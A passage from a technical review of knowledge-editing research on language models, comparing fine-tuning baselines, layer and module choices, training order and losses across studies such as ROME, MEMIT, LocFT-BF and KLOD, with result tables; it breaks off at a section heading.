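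In the run with 512 facts, Zhu and colleagues tried to protect the unmodified facts by adding an equal number of sentences about them to every batch. Accuracy on unmodified facts fell from 21.06% to 18.51% for layer 0 and rose by less than a percentage point for layer 11. This could mean that the layer had no room for both kinds of fact, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to an imbalance in training, which went through the modified sentences ten times but covered only about a tenth of the unmodified ones. Fine-tuning one more layer at a time on the same facts would have tested the capacity explanation more directly than comparing one layer with all twelve.

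Capacity also cannot explain why the best layer changed, since every layer in BERT-Base has the same number of weights. Localization cannot easily explain it either, because the model before editing was the same whether Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts or 512, so the old facts were stored in the same places. The effect of the preliminary fine-tuning is weaker evidence against localization, because training every layer on T-REx may have moved the facts. The position explanation fits better, but only if the best position depends on how many facts an editor changes. This reading is tentative, because the experiment covered three of the twelve layers and used a limit chosen separately for each number of facts.

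### The fine-tuning baselines for ROME

Meng and colleagues narrowed the method by training only the down-projection of one layer and editing one fact at a time from a single prompt. They used Adam with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and stopped when the loss reached 0.03. In their view, training only MLP weights already gave fine-tuning an advantage over "blind optimization", because it used part of their finding about where models recall facts.

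They did not borrow the layer. They chose it by a sweep, in which they fine-tuned different layers on 50 randomly selected CounterFact records for at most 25 steps per edit. For the version with a limit on weight changes, they also tried three limits. The sweep led to a different layer in nearly every case:

| Model and method | Layer | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
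| GPT-2 XL, unedited | – | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, no limit | 1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, with limit | 0 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, no limit | 21 | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, with limit | 0 | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

The scores come from 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The unedited models score above zero on reliability because Meng's test is lenient.

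In GPT-2 XL, the limit raised specificity by 30 points and lowered paraphrase generalization by 39. The two versions trained adjacent layers, so most of that difference probably comes from the limit. The GPT-J comparison is much harder to interpret because the version without a limit trained layer 21 of 28 and the version with one trained layer 0, so depth may account for some of the gap.

Fine-tuning without a limit also damaged the ordinary text that GPT-J generated. After an edit giving the musician Garth Knox's birthplace as Frankfurt, the model wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and kept repeating the word. Across the test set, the score for varied wording dropped from 621.8 to 387.8 without a limit, while the version with a limit scored 622.8. So GPT-J's 96.6% for paraphrases partly reflects the model's new tendency to give the edited answer anywhere.

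Meng and colleagues chose the layers using only 50 records, which contain 100 paraphrases and 500 prompts about neighbors. At a specificity near 40%, the standard error would be about two points if all 500 prompts were independent. It is probably larger, because each record's ten neighbor prompts share the same old answer. In GPT-2 XL, they preferred layer 1 to layer 0 because specificity was slightly higher, but that difference could easily be noise. In GPT-J, they picked layer 21 because specificity had a relative peak there.

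Meng and colleagues also tested ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL, and it worked best in the middle layers. They chose layer 18, which *In-Context Editing* (2024) lists as 17, probably because it counts from 0. At that layer, ROME reached 96.4% paraphrase generalization and 75.4% specificity, well ahead of both fine-tuning baselines. On the same model and dataset, the best layer for fine-tuning was near the bottom, while ROME's was about a third of the way up. A good layer for a closed-form edit was therefore not necessarily the best one to fine-tune, at least in a sweep this small.

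Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which weights to train in one fine-tuning experiment. They trained the query, key and value matrices at layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where attention had its strongest causal effect, and limited each weight's change to 0.001. After an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed the original prompt correctly. But when asked to continue "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", it answered with the Eiffel Tower, while the model edited with ROME answered with St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues found the same contrast over 350 records and concluded that late attention determines word choice while middle MLP modules hold knowledge. The experiment cannot support so broad a conclusion, because the two edits differed in method and depth as well as module. One fine-tuned late attention, and the other made a closed-form edit to a middle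 MLP.

### How ROME's layer became the default

Researchers initially used different layers for the baseline. *MQuAKE* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, fine-tuned layer 21 of GPT-J with a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Meng and colleagues had used that layer in one of their GPT-J baselines and that limit in the other, but they had not selected the two together. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, *MQuAKE* fine-tuned the last layer, 31, but ran ROME at layer 9. Hase and colleagues kept the clamp from Zhu's paper and varied the layer as part of their experiment.

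FT-L became associated with causal tracing through later descriptions, including the one by Yao and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* credits FT-L to Meng and colleagues and says that it trains the layer that causal tracing identified in the ROME paper. This is accurate for the later baseline but not for Meng and colleagues' own baseline. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* repeats the description and cites both original papers. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits a baseline at ROME's layer to Zhu and colleagues, whose paper appeared more than a year before ROME.

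Convenience probably explains the change. Meng's baseline and ROME both modify one down-projection, so running them at the same layer isolates the effect of the update method there and avoids a separate sweep for every new model. The comparison may still be unfair to fine-tuning, because the layer was chosen for ROME and fine-tuning might work better at another.

The layer borrowed from ROME also varied between papers. *In-Context Editing* ran ROME at layer 5 of Llama 2, while *MQuAKE* used layer 9 of the closely related Vicuna. For its FT-L and FT-M baselines, *In-Context Editing* used MEMIT's layers, 13 to 17 in GPT-2 and 4 to 8 in Llama 2, because training several layers performed better. FT-L could therefore mean training layer 0, ROME's layer or five adjacent layers, so a low score in one paper is weak evidence about the baseline in another.

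## Sweeps over every layer and module in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

Fine-tuning at ROME's layer did not show whether another location would work better. Yang and colleagues tested this in three open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In every layer, they tried tuning five locations: the whole layer, the attention module, the MLP module, the up-projection alone and the down-projection alone. This gave 160 locations each in Llama and Mistral, which have 32 layers, and 140 in Qwen, which has 28.

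In each of these 460 runs, Yang and colleagues trained one location on 1,000 zsRE edits, then measured reliability, paraphrase generalization and capability. They assessed capability with GSM8K, MMLU and WMT16, a German–English translation test.

Yang and colleagues picked the five options because earlier researchers favored different modules. Those who adapt models to new tasks with little compute usually train attention, while those who edit facts favor the MLP, especially the down-projection. No run trained the gate-projection alone or a single attention matrix, so the narrowest attention option trains four matrices. Yang and colleagues also tried training several layers at once and the full model, but dropped both because the edits performed poorly and general abilities suffered.

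### Nearly every location could learn the edits

Reliability was close to perfect for almost any module in any layer. It dropped at a few layers when Yang and colleagues trained the whole layer, the attention module or the full MLP, but stayed high at every layer when they trained the down-projection.

In slides for an April 2026 talk, Yang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that models store knowledge in particular places. It counts against one strong version of that idea, in which an editor can change a fact only where the model stores it, but is compatible with weaker versions. For example, a model trained at layer 30 may still retrieve the old answer in layer 10 and then override it, as Hase and colleagues suggested.

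Every location in the sweep also probably had enough capacity for the test's 1,000 edits, which have short answers. The smallest location is an attention module in Qwen2.5-7B with 29.4 million weights, or about 29,000 per edit. Each of its matrices takes inputs with 3,584 entries, so by the strictest count from earlier, each can map 3,584 independent inputs to any outputs. The capacity explanation would therefore predict near-perfect reliability here too.

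### Paraphrases favored early layers

Paraphrase generalization varied much more. In all three models it peaked in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and then fell again. Training the whole layer or the full MLP gave better generalization than training either projection alone.

The position explanation plausibly accounts for the early peak. In the zsRE question about when the Panzer 58 was commissioned, the early-layer key at the end of "Panzer 58" probably depends mostly on the name. An edit that acts at that token would therefore affect any rewording that keeps the name, and many attention modules follow that can carry the change to the answer. But other questions about the Panzer 58 share nearly the same key, so the edit could change their answers too.

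The later peak is harder to explain. By layers 20 to 25, attention may have brought information about the subject and the relation together at the end of the question, so an edit there could depend more on the question's meaning than on its wording. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Capability favored single projections and later layers

The up-projection and the down-projection preserved capability better and more consistently than the other three options. Like generalization, capability peaked in both early and late layers, but its late peak was higher. Fine-tuning a late layer instead of an early one therefore tended to preserve more capability, but the edit carried over to fewer paraphrases. Fine-tuning a single projection instead of a whole module had the same two effects.

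A model can score lower on capability tests without losing a skill. Yang and colleagues put an end-of-sequence token after each new answer, and zsRE answers are only a few words long, so a model trained on 1,000 of them may learn to stop early. That would hurt it on GSM8K, where solutions take several steps, and in translation, but probably much less on multiple-choice questions. Some locations may preserve capability better only because training there makes the model less likely to cut its other answers short.

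### The chosen locations

Yang and colleagues chose one location per model for the rest of their experiments:

| Model | Location | Depth | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Down-projection of layer 22 | 23rd of 32 layers | 58.7 million |
| Mistral-7B | Whole layer 23 | 24th of 32 layers | 218.1 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection of layer 6 | 7th of 28 layers | 67.9 million |

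Yang and colleagues also draw a general rule from the sweep, which is to train the down-projection of a later layer. Only Llama's best location fits this rule. Mistral's is a whole late layer, and Qwen's is the down-projection of an early layer. They note that later layers still gave strong results in Qwen, so the rule may work well as a default even where another location is best.

The Qwen results also show that the trade-off can be avoided. After 1,000 zsRE edits at layer 6, paraphrase generalization was 83.4%, and the average score on five capability benchmarks rose slightly, from 58.5 to 59.3.

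They ranked capability above generalization for two reasons. They consider it essential that an edited model keep its general abilities, and they expect more varied training text to repair weak generalization, since each edit came with only one question and answer. Their later experiments partly support the second reason. Adding copies of each CounterFact prompt with random text in front raised generalization from 33.2% to 50.9% in Llama and from 39.5% to 49.7% in Mistral, while capability changed by less than a point. But changes to training can also help capability, since FT-M preserved much more of it when they fine-tuned with larger mini-batches. If training can improve both, whether to rank capability first depends on the user's needs. Someone who needs an edit to work under any wording could reasonably start with an early layer.

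### The same layer or the same relative depth

A full sweep of a 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues tried two simpler ways of choosing a layer in larger Qwen2.5 models. One was to train layer 6, as in the 7B model, and the other was to train the layer at the same relative depth, which is layer 19 in the 80-layer 72B model. In every case they trained the down-projection on 1,000 zsRE edits.

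| Model | Generalization, layer 6 | Generalization, same relative depth | Change in capability, layer 6 | Change in capability, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.8% | 77.9% | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0% | 68.2% | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.3% | 68.3% | −1.2 | −1.0 |

Reliability was at least 98.6% in all six runs. Generalization differed by at most three points between layers, and not always in the same direction. The only large difference was in the 32B model, where capability was 4.5 points higher at the deeper layer. Every location in the table lies in the first quarter of its model. Within that range, the exact layer seems to matter little for generalization, but the comparison can't show whether late layers preserve more capability in large models.

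They also tried the late-layer rule on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP module consists of several smaller networks (experts) and only some of them process any given token. They trained the down-projection of layer 20's shared expert, which processes every token. With 1,000 edits from another dataset, QAEdit, reliability was 96.3% and generalization 40.7%. Capability fell from 47.1 before editing to 45.6. The rule gave a usable location, but they tried no other layer in this model, so the result does not show that a late layer was better than an earlier one.

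### Module size or training strength

Yang and colleagues do not report the sweep's learning rate or whether they retuned it for each location. This matters because a location's scores depend on how much training changes the weights there. Adam's first step moves every trainable weight about equally far, so training all three MLP matrices probably changes the MLP's output more than training the down-projection alone.

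In the earlier toy case, stronger training made the edit generalize to the paraphrase and then spread to the neighbor. Larger modules in the sweep similarly had better generalization and lower capability, so part of the apparent effect of module size could be due to training strength.

The best learning rate could also depend on depth. A change in layer 5 passes through many more layers than a change in layer 25. The norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so a shift of fixed size is proportionally larger in early layers. One learning rate for all layers might therefore be too high for early ones and too low for late ones. A fairer comparison would train every location at several learning rates and compare capability between runs with equal generalization.

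Training details can also change the results at a fixed location. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues repeated their main tests in LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library, without changing the locations. With 3,000 zsRE edits to layer 23 of Mistral, generalization rose from 49.6% to 71.4%, while capability fell only from 42.7 to 41.4. In Qwen, generalization rose by just 1.3 points. They attribute the differences to details such as whether the loss averages over tokens or over whole examples. The exact order of the locations by generalization may therefore depend on the training code.

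### Choosing and testing on the same benchmarks

The three capability benchmarks in the sweep are also among the five in the final tests. The final tests use 3,000 zsRE edits, and Yang and colleagues do not say whether these include the 1,000 used in the sweep. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is, and testing it on the same questions does not correct this.

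A rough calculation suggests that picking the best location inflates its score only slightly. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy of 75% its standard error is about 1.2 points, which contributes 0.4 points to an average over three benchmarks. If all 160 locations in Llama were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the best score would be about one point too high. The true figure is probably lower, because every location was tested on the same questions. An error of that size could change which of layers 22 and 23 scores higher, but it could not produce a large difference between early and late layers.

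The chosen locations also worked on edits that were not used in the sweep. On 930 medical facts, reliability was about 98% in all three models. Capability fell by 0.3 points in Llama and 3.4 in Mistral, and rose by 1.4 in Qwen. Mistral is the only model in which Yang and colleagues trained a whole layer, so the larger module may have caused its drop. Mistral may also be easier to damage, since several other editing methods damaged it badly.

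### No measure of neighboring facts

The most serious gap in the sweep is that it doesn't measure specificity. Yang and colleagues measured capability instead, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of damage to unrelated knowledge. Capability tests detect general breakdown, which is a real danger after a thousand edits, but not changed answers about similar subjects.

The missing measurement could change which layer looks best. If edits to early layers generalize well because those layers respond to the subject's name, the edited model may also give the new answer to unrelated questions about that subject. Late layers are not necessarily safer. Of Meng and colleagues' GPT-J baselines, the one that did the most damage to neighboring facts trained layer 21 of 28. That is about the same relative depth as the locations chosen for Llama and Mistral, although the training was very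 different.

### A 2026 sweep with a closed-form editor

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also chose layers by measuring edits directly, but they used MEMIT instead of fine-tuning. Masked diffusion models start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, and every token can draw on text on both sides. Park and Jo compared these with ordinary models of the same size, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They edited 500 CounterFact facts using a window of four adjacent layers, which they moved up the model one layer at a time.

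For each model, they picked the window with the best combined rank on reliability and paraphrase generalization. This gave layers 1 to 4 in Llama, 7 to 10 in Qwen, and 4 to 7 in the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. They left specificity out of the ranking because the windows with the highest specificity tended to under-edit. An edit that barely changes the model also leaves neighboring facts unchanged, so it can score high on specificity even when it fails.

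In the sweep by Yang and colleagues, nearly every location learned the edits, so failed edits cannot explain why late layers had higher capability scores. Edits to late layers also generalized less, which could explain the scores, because an edit that works only for the exact prompt may disturb little else.

The two sweeps seem to disagree about Llama, where MEMIT worked best at layers 1 to 4 and Yang and colleagues chose layer 22 for fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement may come from how the layers were ranked. Fine-tuning also generalized best in early layers, about 3 to 8, but Yang and colleagues passed over them to preserve capability. In Qwen, they did choose an early layer, and it is adjacent to the window Park and Jo selected. The agreement on early layers is only suggestive, because the studies differ in editing method, dataset and number of layers edited.

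Park and Jo ran a smaller search on three more masked diffusion models, with 100 facts and five windows. Each entry gives reliability, then paraphrase generalization:

| Model | Layers 0–3 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 4–7 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 (8B) | 89%, 48% | 95%, 57% | 95%, 59% | 95%, 56% | 94%, 53% |
| DiffuLLaMA (7B) | 93%, 57% | 96%, 67% | 94%, 58% | 91%, 47% | 86%, 42% |
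| DiffuGPT-m (355M) | 81%, 41% | 81%, 46% | 84%, 51% | 91%, 52% | 89%, 39% |

In the two larger models, the choice of layer affects generalization more than reliability, as it did with fine-tuning. The small differences mean little with only 100 facts. In LLaDA-1.5, the three middle windows are practically tied.

They also varied the token at which MEMIT makes the edit. In DiffuLLaMA, reliability was 96% at the last token of the subject, 33% at the token right after it and zero at the answer slot. This fits the idea that edits to early layers work through the subject's name. The evidence is indirect for fine-tuning, which changes a matrix's output at every token and can't be limited to one.

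Park and Jo did include one fine-tuning baseline, on LLaDA, which limited how much the weights could change. They tuned the strength of this limit but report no comparison of layers. After 500 CounterFact edits, reliability was 99% and average capability was 76.2, against 76.3 for the unedited model, but paraphrase generalization was only 28%, compared with 56% for MEMIT. The comparison may favor MEMIT because it prepares each edit with random text in front of the prompt, much like CounterFact's paraphrases. Even so, the baseline shows that an edited model can keep nearly all its capability while most edits fail when the prompt changes.

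### Attention compared with the MLP

According to Yang and colleagues, single projections preserve capability better because a more localized update causes less disruption. If "more localized" means fewer weights, training the attention module should have preserved capability best. It is the smallest of the five options in all three models, at about 70% of the size of a down-projection in Llama and Mistral and less than half in Qwen. However, the two MLP projections preserved capability best.

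The number of weights may still contribute. The full MLP is three times the size of one projection and preserved less capability, which fits the capacity explanation. But something else must explain why attention differs. It could be the number of matrices, because the attention option trains four at once, and changes to the query and key matrices multiply each other's effects. The learning rate may also have suited attention less well.

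The structure of the MLP suggests another possible reason. Suppose only the up-projection is trainable. Let $x$ be the module's input at a token of the edit prompt and $g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)$ the gate values there, with $x'$ and $g'$ for another prompt. After one step of plain gradient descent, the module's output for the other prompt shifts by

$$-\eta\,(x \cdot x')\,W_{down}\big(g \odot g' \odot W_{down}^{\top}\delta\big)$$

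As before, the shift depends on how similar the inputs are, but it also depends on the gates. An entry contributes almost nothing if its gate is close to zero for either prompt, so two prompts with similar inputs can interfere very little if they open different gates. The same is true of the down-projection, because its key is the product of the gate values and the up-projection's output.

Attention matrices have no such gate. How much a change to the value matrix affects another prompt depends on how similar that prompt's tokens are to those in the edit text and how much attention they receive. A change to the query or key matrix can redirect attention in prompts unrelated to the edit. This might be why editing attention matrices did more damage while changing fewer weights, although the sweep did not test this explanation.

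Older evidence from other kinds of editing also favors the MLP. One editor from 2021 trains a second network to convert gradients into weight changes. Its developers found that, in large models, editing MLP weights worked consistently better than editing attention weights. The late-attention experiment by Meng and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but it compared fine-tuned attention with a closed-form MLP edit at a different depth.

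Attention may still hold facts, and Yang and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that both attention and MLP modules can encode knowledge. One of the studies introduced PMET, a method related to MEMIT. According to Park and Jo, PMET optimizes changes to the attention and MLP outputs together but uses only the MLP change to update the weights. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about training attention itself, because an attention module can help an editor find a better MLP edit without being a good place to make the change.

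A more direct test would train one attention matrix at a time. In Llama-3-8B, the attention output matrix has 16.8 million weights, and training it leaves the attention pattern in that layer unchanged. Researchers could compare the effects of training this matrix and training 16.8 million randomly chosen weights from the same layer's down-projection, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. If training the attention matrix still did more damage, neither the number of weights nor a shift in that layer's attention pattern could be the reason.

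## Restricted compared with full fine-tuning, from one thousand to 100,000 edits

The sweep compared one location with another, but did not settle whether training part of a model is better than training all of it. Older results can't settle this either, because most papers that reported poor scores for single-layer fine-tuning also trained in an unusual order. They trained on each edit until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. Each epoch covers the whole set of edits in shuffled order, so the model trains on every edit many times.

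### One edit at a time or in epochs

To measure the effect of the order alone, Yang and colleagues trained FT-M on 1,000 zsRE edits in both ways. They kept the tuning location and the other settings fixed and computed each step from a single edit. Each entry gives the score for one edit at a time, then for epochs:

| Model | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Capability | Capability before editing |
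|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

They also split the 1,000 edits into five groups and tracked each group's scores in Llama during training. With depth-first training, the early groups scored high at first, but their scores fell as the model was trained on later groups. With epoch-based training, all five groups improved together.

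Overlapping keys can produce this pattern. Suppose two edits to one matrix have keys of length 1 with similarity 0.6, and their target outputs have length 1 and are at right angles. Training edit A until its output is exact, and then doing the same for edit B, shifts A's output away from its target. If the matrix starts at zero, A ends up with 0.64 of its own target and 0.60 of B's, an error of 0.70. A second pass over both edits cuts the error to 0.25, and a third cuts it to 0.09. Depth-first training stops after the first pass, and with a thousand edits many such errors add up.

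The same change raised AdaLoRA's reliability on Llama from 3.8% to 90.5%. AdaLoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. So the old procedure was bad for fine-tuning in general, and low scores obtained with it are poor evidence against training a single layer.

### Mini-batches and capability

Epochs helped capability much less, and Mistral even lost a little more of it. Mistral's score of 15.6 is about as low as the score can go. A model that guessed would get 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 50% on the sentiment test SST-2, so with zeros on the other three benchmarks it would average 15.

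Yang and colleagues then computed each step from a mini-batch of edits instead of a single edit. Capability after FT-M rose well above its earlier level and exceeded capability after AdaLoRA, while paraphrase generalization fell slightly. They attribute the gain to steadier gradients, since the direction of a step based on one example can vary widely.

Larger batches may also have helped by reducing how far the weights moved in total. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) used the same kind of training on 3,000 edits, with batches of 100 for 25 epochs, or 750 steps. With one edit per step, 25 epochs would take 75,000 steps. On most steps, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so the weights have far less opportunity to move away from their starting values in the mini-batch run. If this helped, mini-batches work partly like the clamp in FT-L.

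### Why FT-L stayed near zero

FT-L did not recover even with epochs, and its reliability was at most 0.6% in all three models on both zsRE and CounterFact. It still did a lot of damage, leaving Llama with a capability score of 23.5 after the zsRE edits.

Yang and colleagues blame FT-L's last-token loss. That explanation makes sense for zsRE but is puzzling for CounterFact, where Jeong and colleagues counted only 40 answers longer than one token among 3,000 edits. In the other edits, the last token is the whole answer. The end-of-sequence token after each answer may explain the zeros. If FT-L treated that token as the last one, it never trained on the answer.

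### How much of the bad reputation came from procedure

Depth-first training accounts for most of the forgotten edits, and updates based on a single edit seem to account for much of the lost capability. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already argued that, given two small changes, ordinary fine-tuning can compete with specialized editors. The loss is computed on the answer given the prompt instead of on the whole text, and extra training is added to protect other facts.

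*LadderEdit* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as a "simple lower-bound baseline", and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still trains FT-L separately for each edit request. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), plain fine-tuning's scores often collapse to near zero across 20,000 edits made in batches of 100.

These papers have a practical reason to train that way, because new facts often arrive over time. Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one and that epoch training can take in new ones as they come. But they got the results for their own method by training on the full set of edits together, which Jeong and colleagues contrast with online editing. Someone who adds facts every week would have to keep the old edits and train on them again, or accept some overwriting.

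Order also matters for closed-form editors. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports the best long-run results when a sequence of closed-form updates is made equivalent to one large batch. Yang and colleagues' complete method, LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline), combines epochs, mini-batches and the locations chosen in the sweep. In their main comparison, on 3,000 edits, it had the highest reliability for all nine pairs of model and dataset, on average 33.7 points ahead of the runner-up. Some of that lead may come from training on every edit repeatedly, which sequential editors such as AlphaEdit did not do.

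According to slides from their April 2026 talk, the effect on capability was at most 0.33%. This matches the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral lost 2.1 to 3.4 points.

### All the weights or one location

Yang and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning and LocFT-BF in the same software, LlamaFactory, with 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. The third, WikiBigEdit, contains real facts from Wikipedia, and they removed any that one of the three models already knew. In Llama on zsRE, reliability was 98.5% with full fine-tuning and 95.1% with restricted fine-tuning. It was at least 95% in every other run. The remaining scores were:

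| Edits | Model | Generalization, full | Generalization, restricted | Capability before | Capability, full | Capability, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Llama-3-8B | 87.6 | 79.1 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 56.0 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 87.4 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 16.1 | 41.4 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 75.7 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B | 95.1 | 71.5 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 56.6 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 95.7 | 58.6 | 44.8 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
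| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 | 41.8 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| WikiBigEdit | Llama-3-8B | 96.6 | 88.2 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 55.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | Mistral-7B | 95.3 | 84.2 | 44.8 | 18.2 | 42.1 |
| WikiBigEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2 | 82.7 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

In all nine rows, full fine-tuning generalized better, by 18 points on average, while restricted fine-tuning kept more capability, by 15 points on average. Restricted fine-tuning is fairly clearly the better choice for Llama and Mistral, because a model that has lost a third of its capability or fallen to guessing level is of little use, however well it has learned the new facts.

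With Qwen, by contrast, full fine-tuning left capability slightly higher on zsRE and only half a point lower on WikiBigEdit, where paraphrase generalization was 13.5 points better than with restriction. On these scores alone, full fine-tuning was arguably the better choice for both datasets. It lowered Qwen's capability noticeably only on CounterFact, by about 5 points.

Restriction also saves time. LocFT-BF took 0.03 to 0.08 seconds per edit in LlamaFactory, compared with about 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

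### Whether full fine-tuning had a fair chance

Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical, continuous editing. Their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because they report no learning rate, number of epochs or early stopping rule for the full runs. Full fine-tuning of Llama trains about 137 times as many weights as LocFT-BF does. Adam moves each weight by a similar amount, so a learning rate that suits one matrix could be far too high for the whole model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) lists many recent fine-tuning papers that did not tune the learning rate.

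The results show some signs of overtraining. After full fine-tuning on CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer to 95.1% of the paraphrases, even though those prompts begin with irrelevant text. In the earlier toy case, an update strong enough to change the answers to distant paraphrases also changed the neighbors. Stopping training sooner might have reduced that generalization somewhat but preserved some capability.

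Qwen's results also suggest that the number of trained weights does not fully explain the damage. All three models have 7 to 8 billion weights, yet the same method on the same edits reduced Mistral to chance-level performance and left Qwen almost unharmed. The learning rate may have happened to suit Qwen, or the models' original training may have differed in some way that mattered. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast between models in instruction tuning. Limiting how far the training signal reaches back into the model preserved more capability than full-depth training. The benefit was largest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 7.2 points, and smaller in the two Qwen models.

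Restricting which weights are trained did not by itself reliably protect a model's capabilities. FT-M trains a single location, but with epochs and one edit per step it left capability scores of 39.3 in Llama, 15.6 in Mistral and 34.3 in Qwen after 1,000 zsRE edits. Full fine-tuning left scores of 40.4, 16.1 and 59.1 after 3,000 edits. Training one location badly, as FT-M did here, was about as harmful as full fine-tuning in Llama and Mistral and much more harmful in Qwen, though the comparison is rough because the runs differ in location, software and number of edits.

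Some evidence for restriction is also hard to explain by overtraining. In Llama on CounterFact, moving LocFT-BF from its original code to LlamaFactory raised paraphrase generalization from 33.2% to 71.5%, while capability fell by only 0.6 points. To find out whether full fine-tuning can improve generalization this much with so little loss of capability, researchers would need to tune the learning rate and stopping point for both methods and compare capability at equal generalization.

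### An independent run that tested neighboring facts

Jeong and colleagues reran LocFT-BF with its official code and published settings, using 3,000 edits and the same locations in Llama and Qwen. They also measured specificity as the share of the edited model's predicted answer tokens that match the unedited model's on the specificity prompts.

| Model and edits | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Capability before | Capability after |
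|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zsRE | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama, CounterFact | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen, zsRE | 99.9 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 54.8 | 50.1 |

The zsRE rows confirm that LocFT-BF learns the edits without reducing the model's capability. However, about half of Llama's predictions on unrelated questions changed while its benchmark average stayed the same, so a capability score can miss widespread changes in a model's answers.

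On CounterFact, almost every prediction Llama made about a neighboring subject changed, for a score of 2%. Three training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same figure, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain it. The test counts any change in the top token, even from one wrong answer to another, but that strictness alone could hardly produce such a low score.

The capability result contradicts the original paper. Yang and colleagues reported a drop from 57.3 to 57.1 for the same model, location, dataset and number of edits, while Jeong and colleagues found a drop of 20 points. The two groups clearly used different benchmark setups, since their scores before editing differ, but this would not obviously explain why one loss was negligible and the other large. The claim that LocFT-BF preserves capability is well supported for zsRE, but uncertain for CounterFact in Llama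 until someone finds the cause of the discrepancy.

Jeong and colleagues blame the training loss for the damage to specificity. The usual loss can make Glasgow more probable by raising its score or lowering the scores of other tokens. It lowers the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so a likely old answer such as Ankara is lowered strongly. Ankara's score would also fall, by a smaller amount, for a prompt about TRT Haber with a similar key.

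Their alternative, KLOD, stops training an answer token once its probability reaches 85%. It also adds two penalties, one for changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens at that position and one for changing the model's predictions within the prompt. They tested different combinations on CounterFact, always training the down-projection of layer 22 in Llama:

| Training loss | Generalization | Specificity | Capability |
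|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (LocFT-BF) | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Stop at 85%, no penalties | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Stop at 85%, prompt penalty | 52.7 | 9.2 | 60.8 |
| Stop at 85%, other-token penalty | 52.1 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| Stop at 85%, both penalties (KLOD) | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

Reliability was at least 99.6% throughout. Specificity ranged from 2% to 45% with the same matrix and the same 58.7 million trainable weights, so neither the location nor the number of weights determined how far the edits spread. KLOD's gain came partly, but not entirely, from reduced paraphrase generalization. Raising its probability threshold from 85% to nearly 100% gave 62.4% generalization, 19.5% specificity and a capability score of 57.7, all better than LocFT-BF. Jeong and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether restricting which weights are trained protects neighboring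 facts at all.

### From 3,000 edits to 100,000

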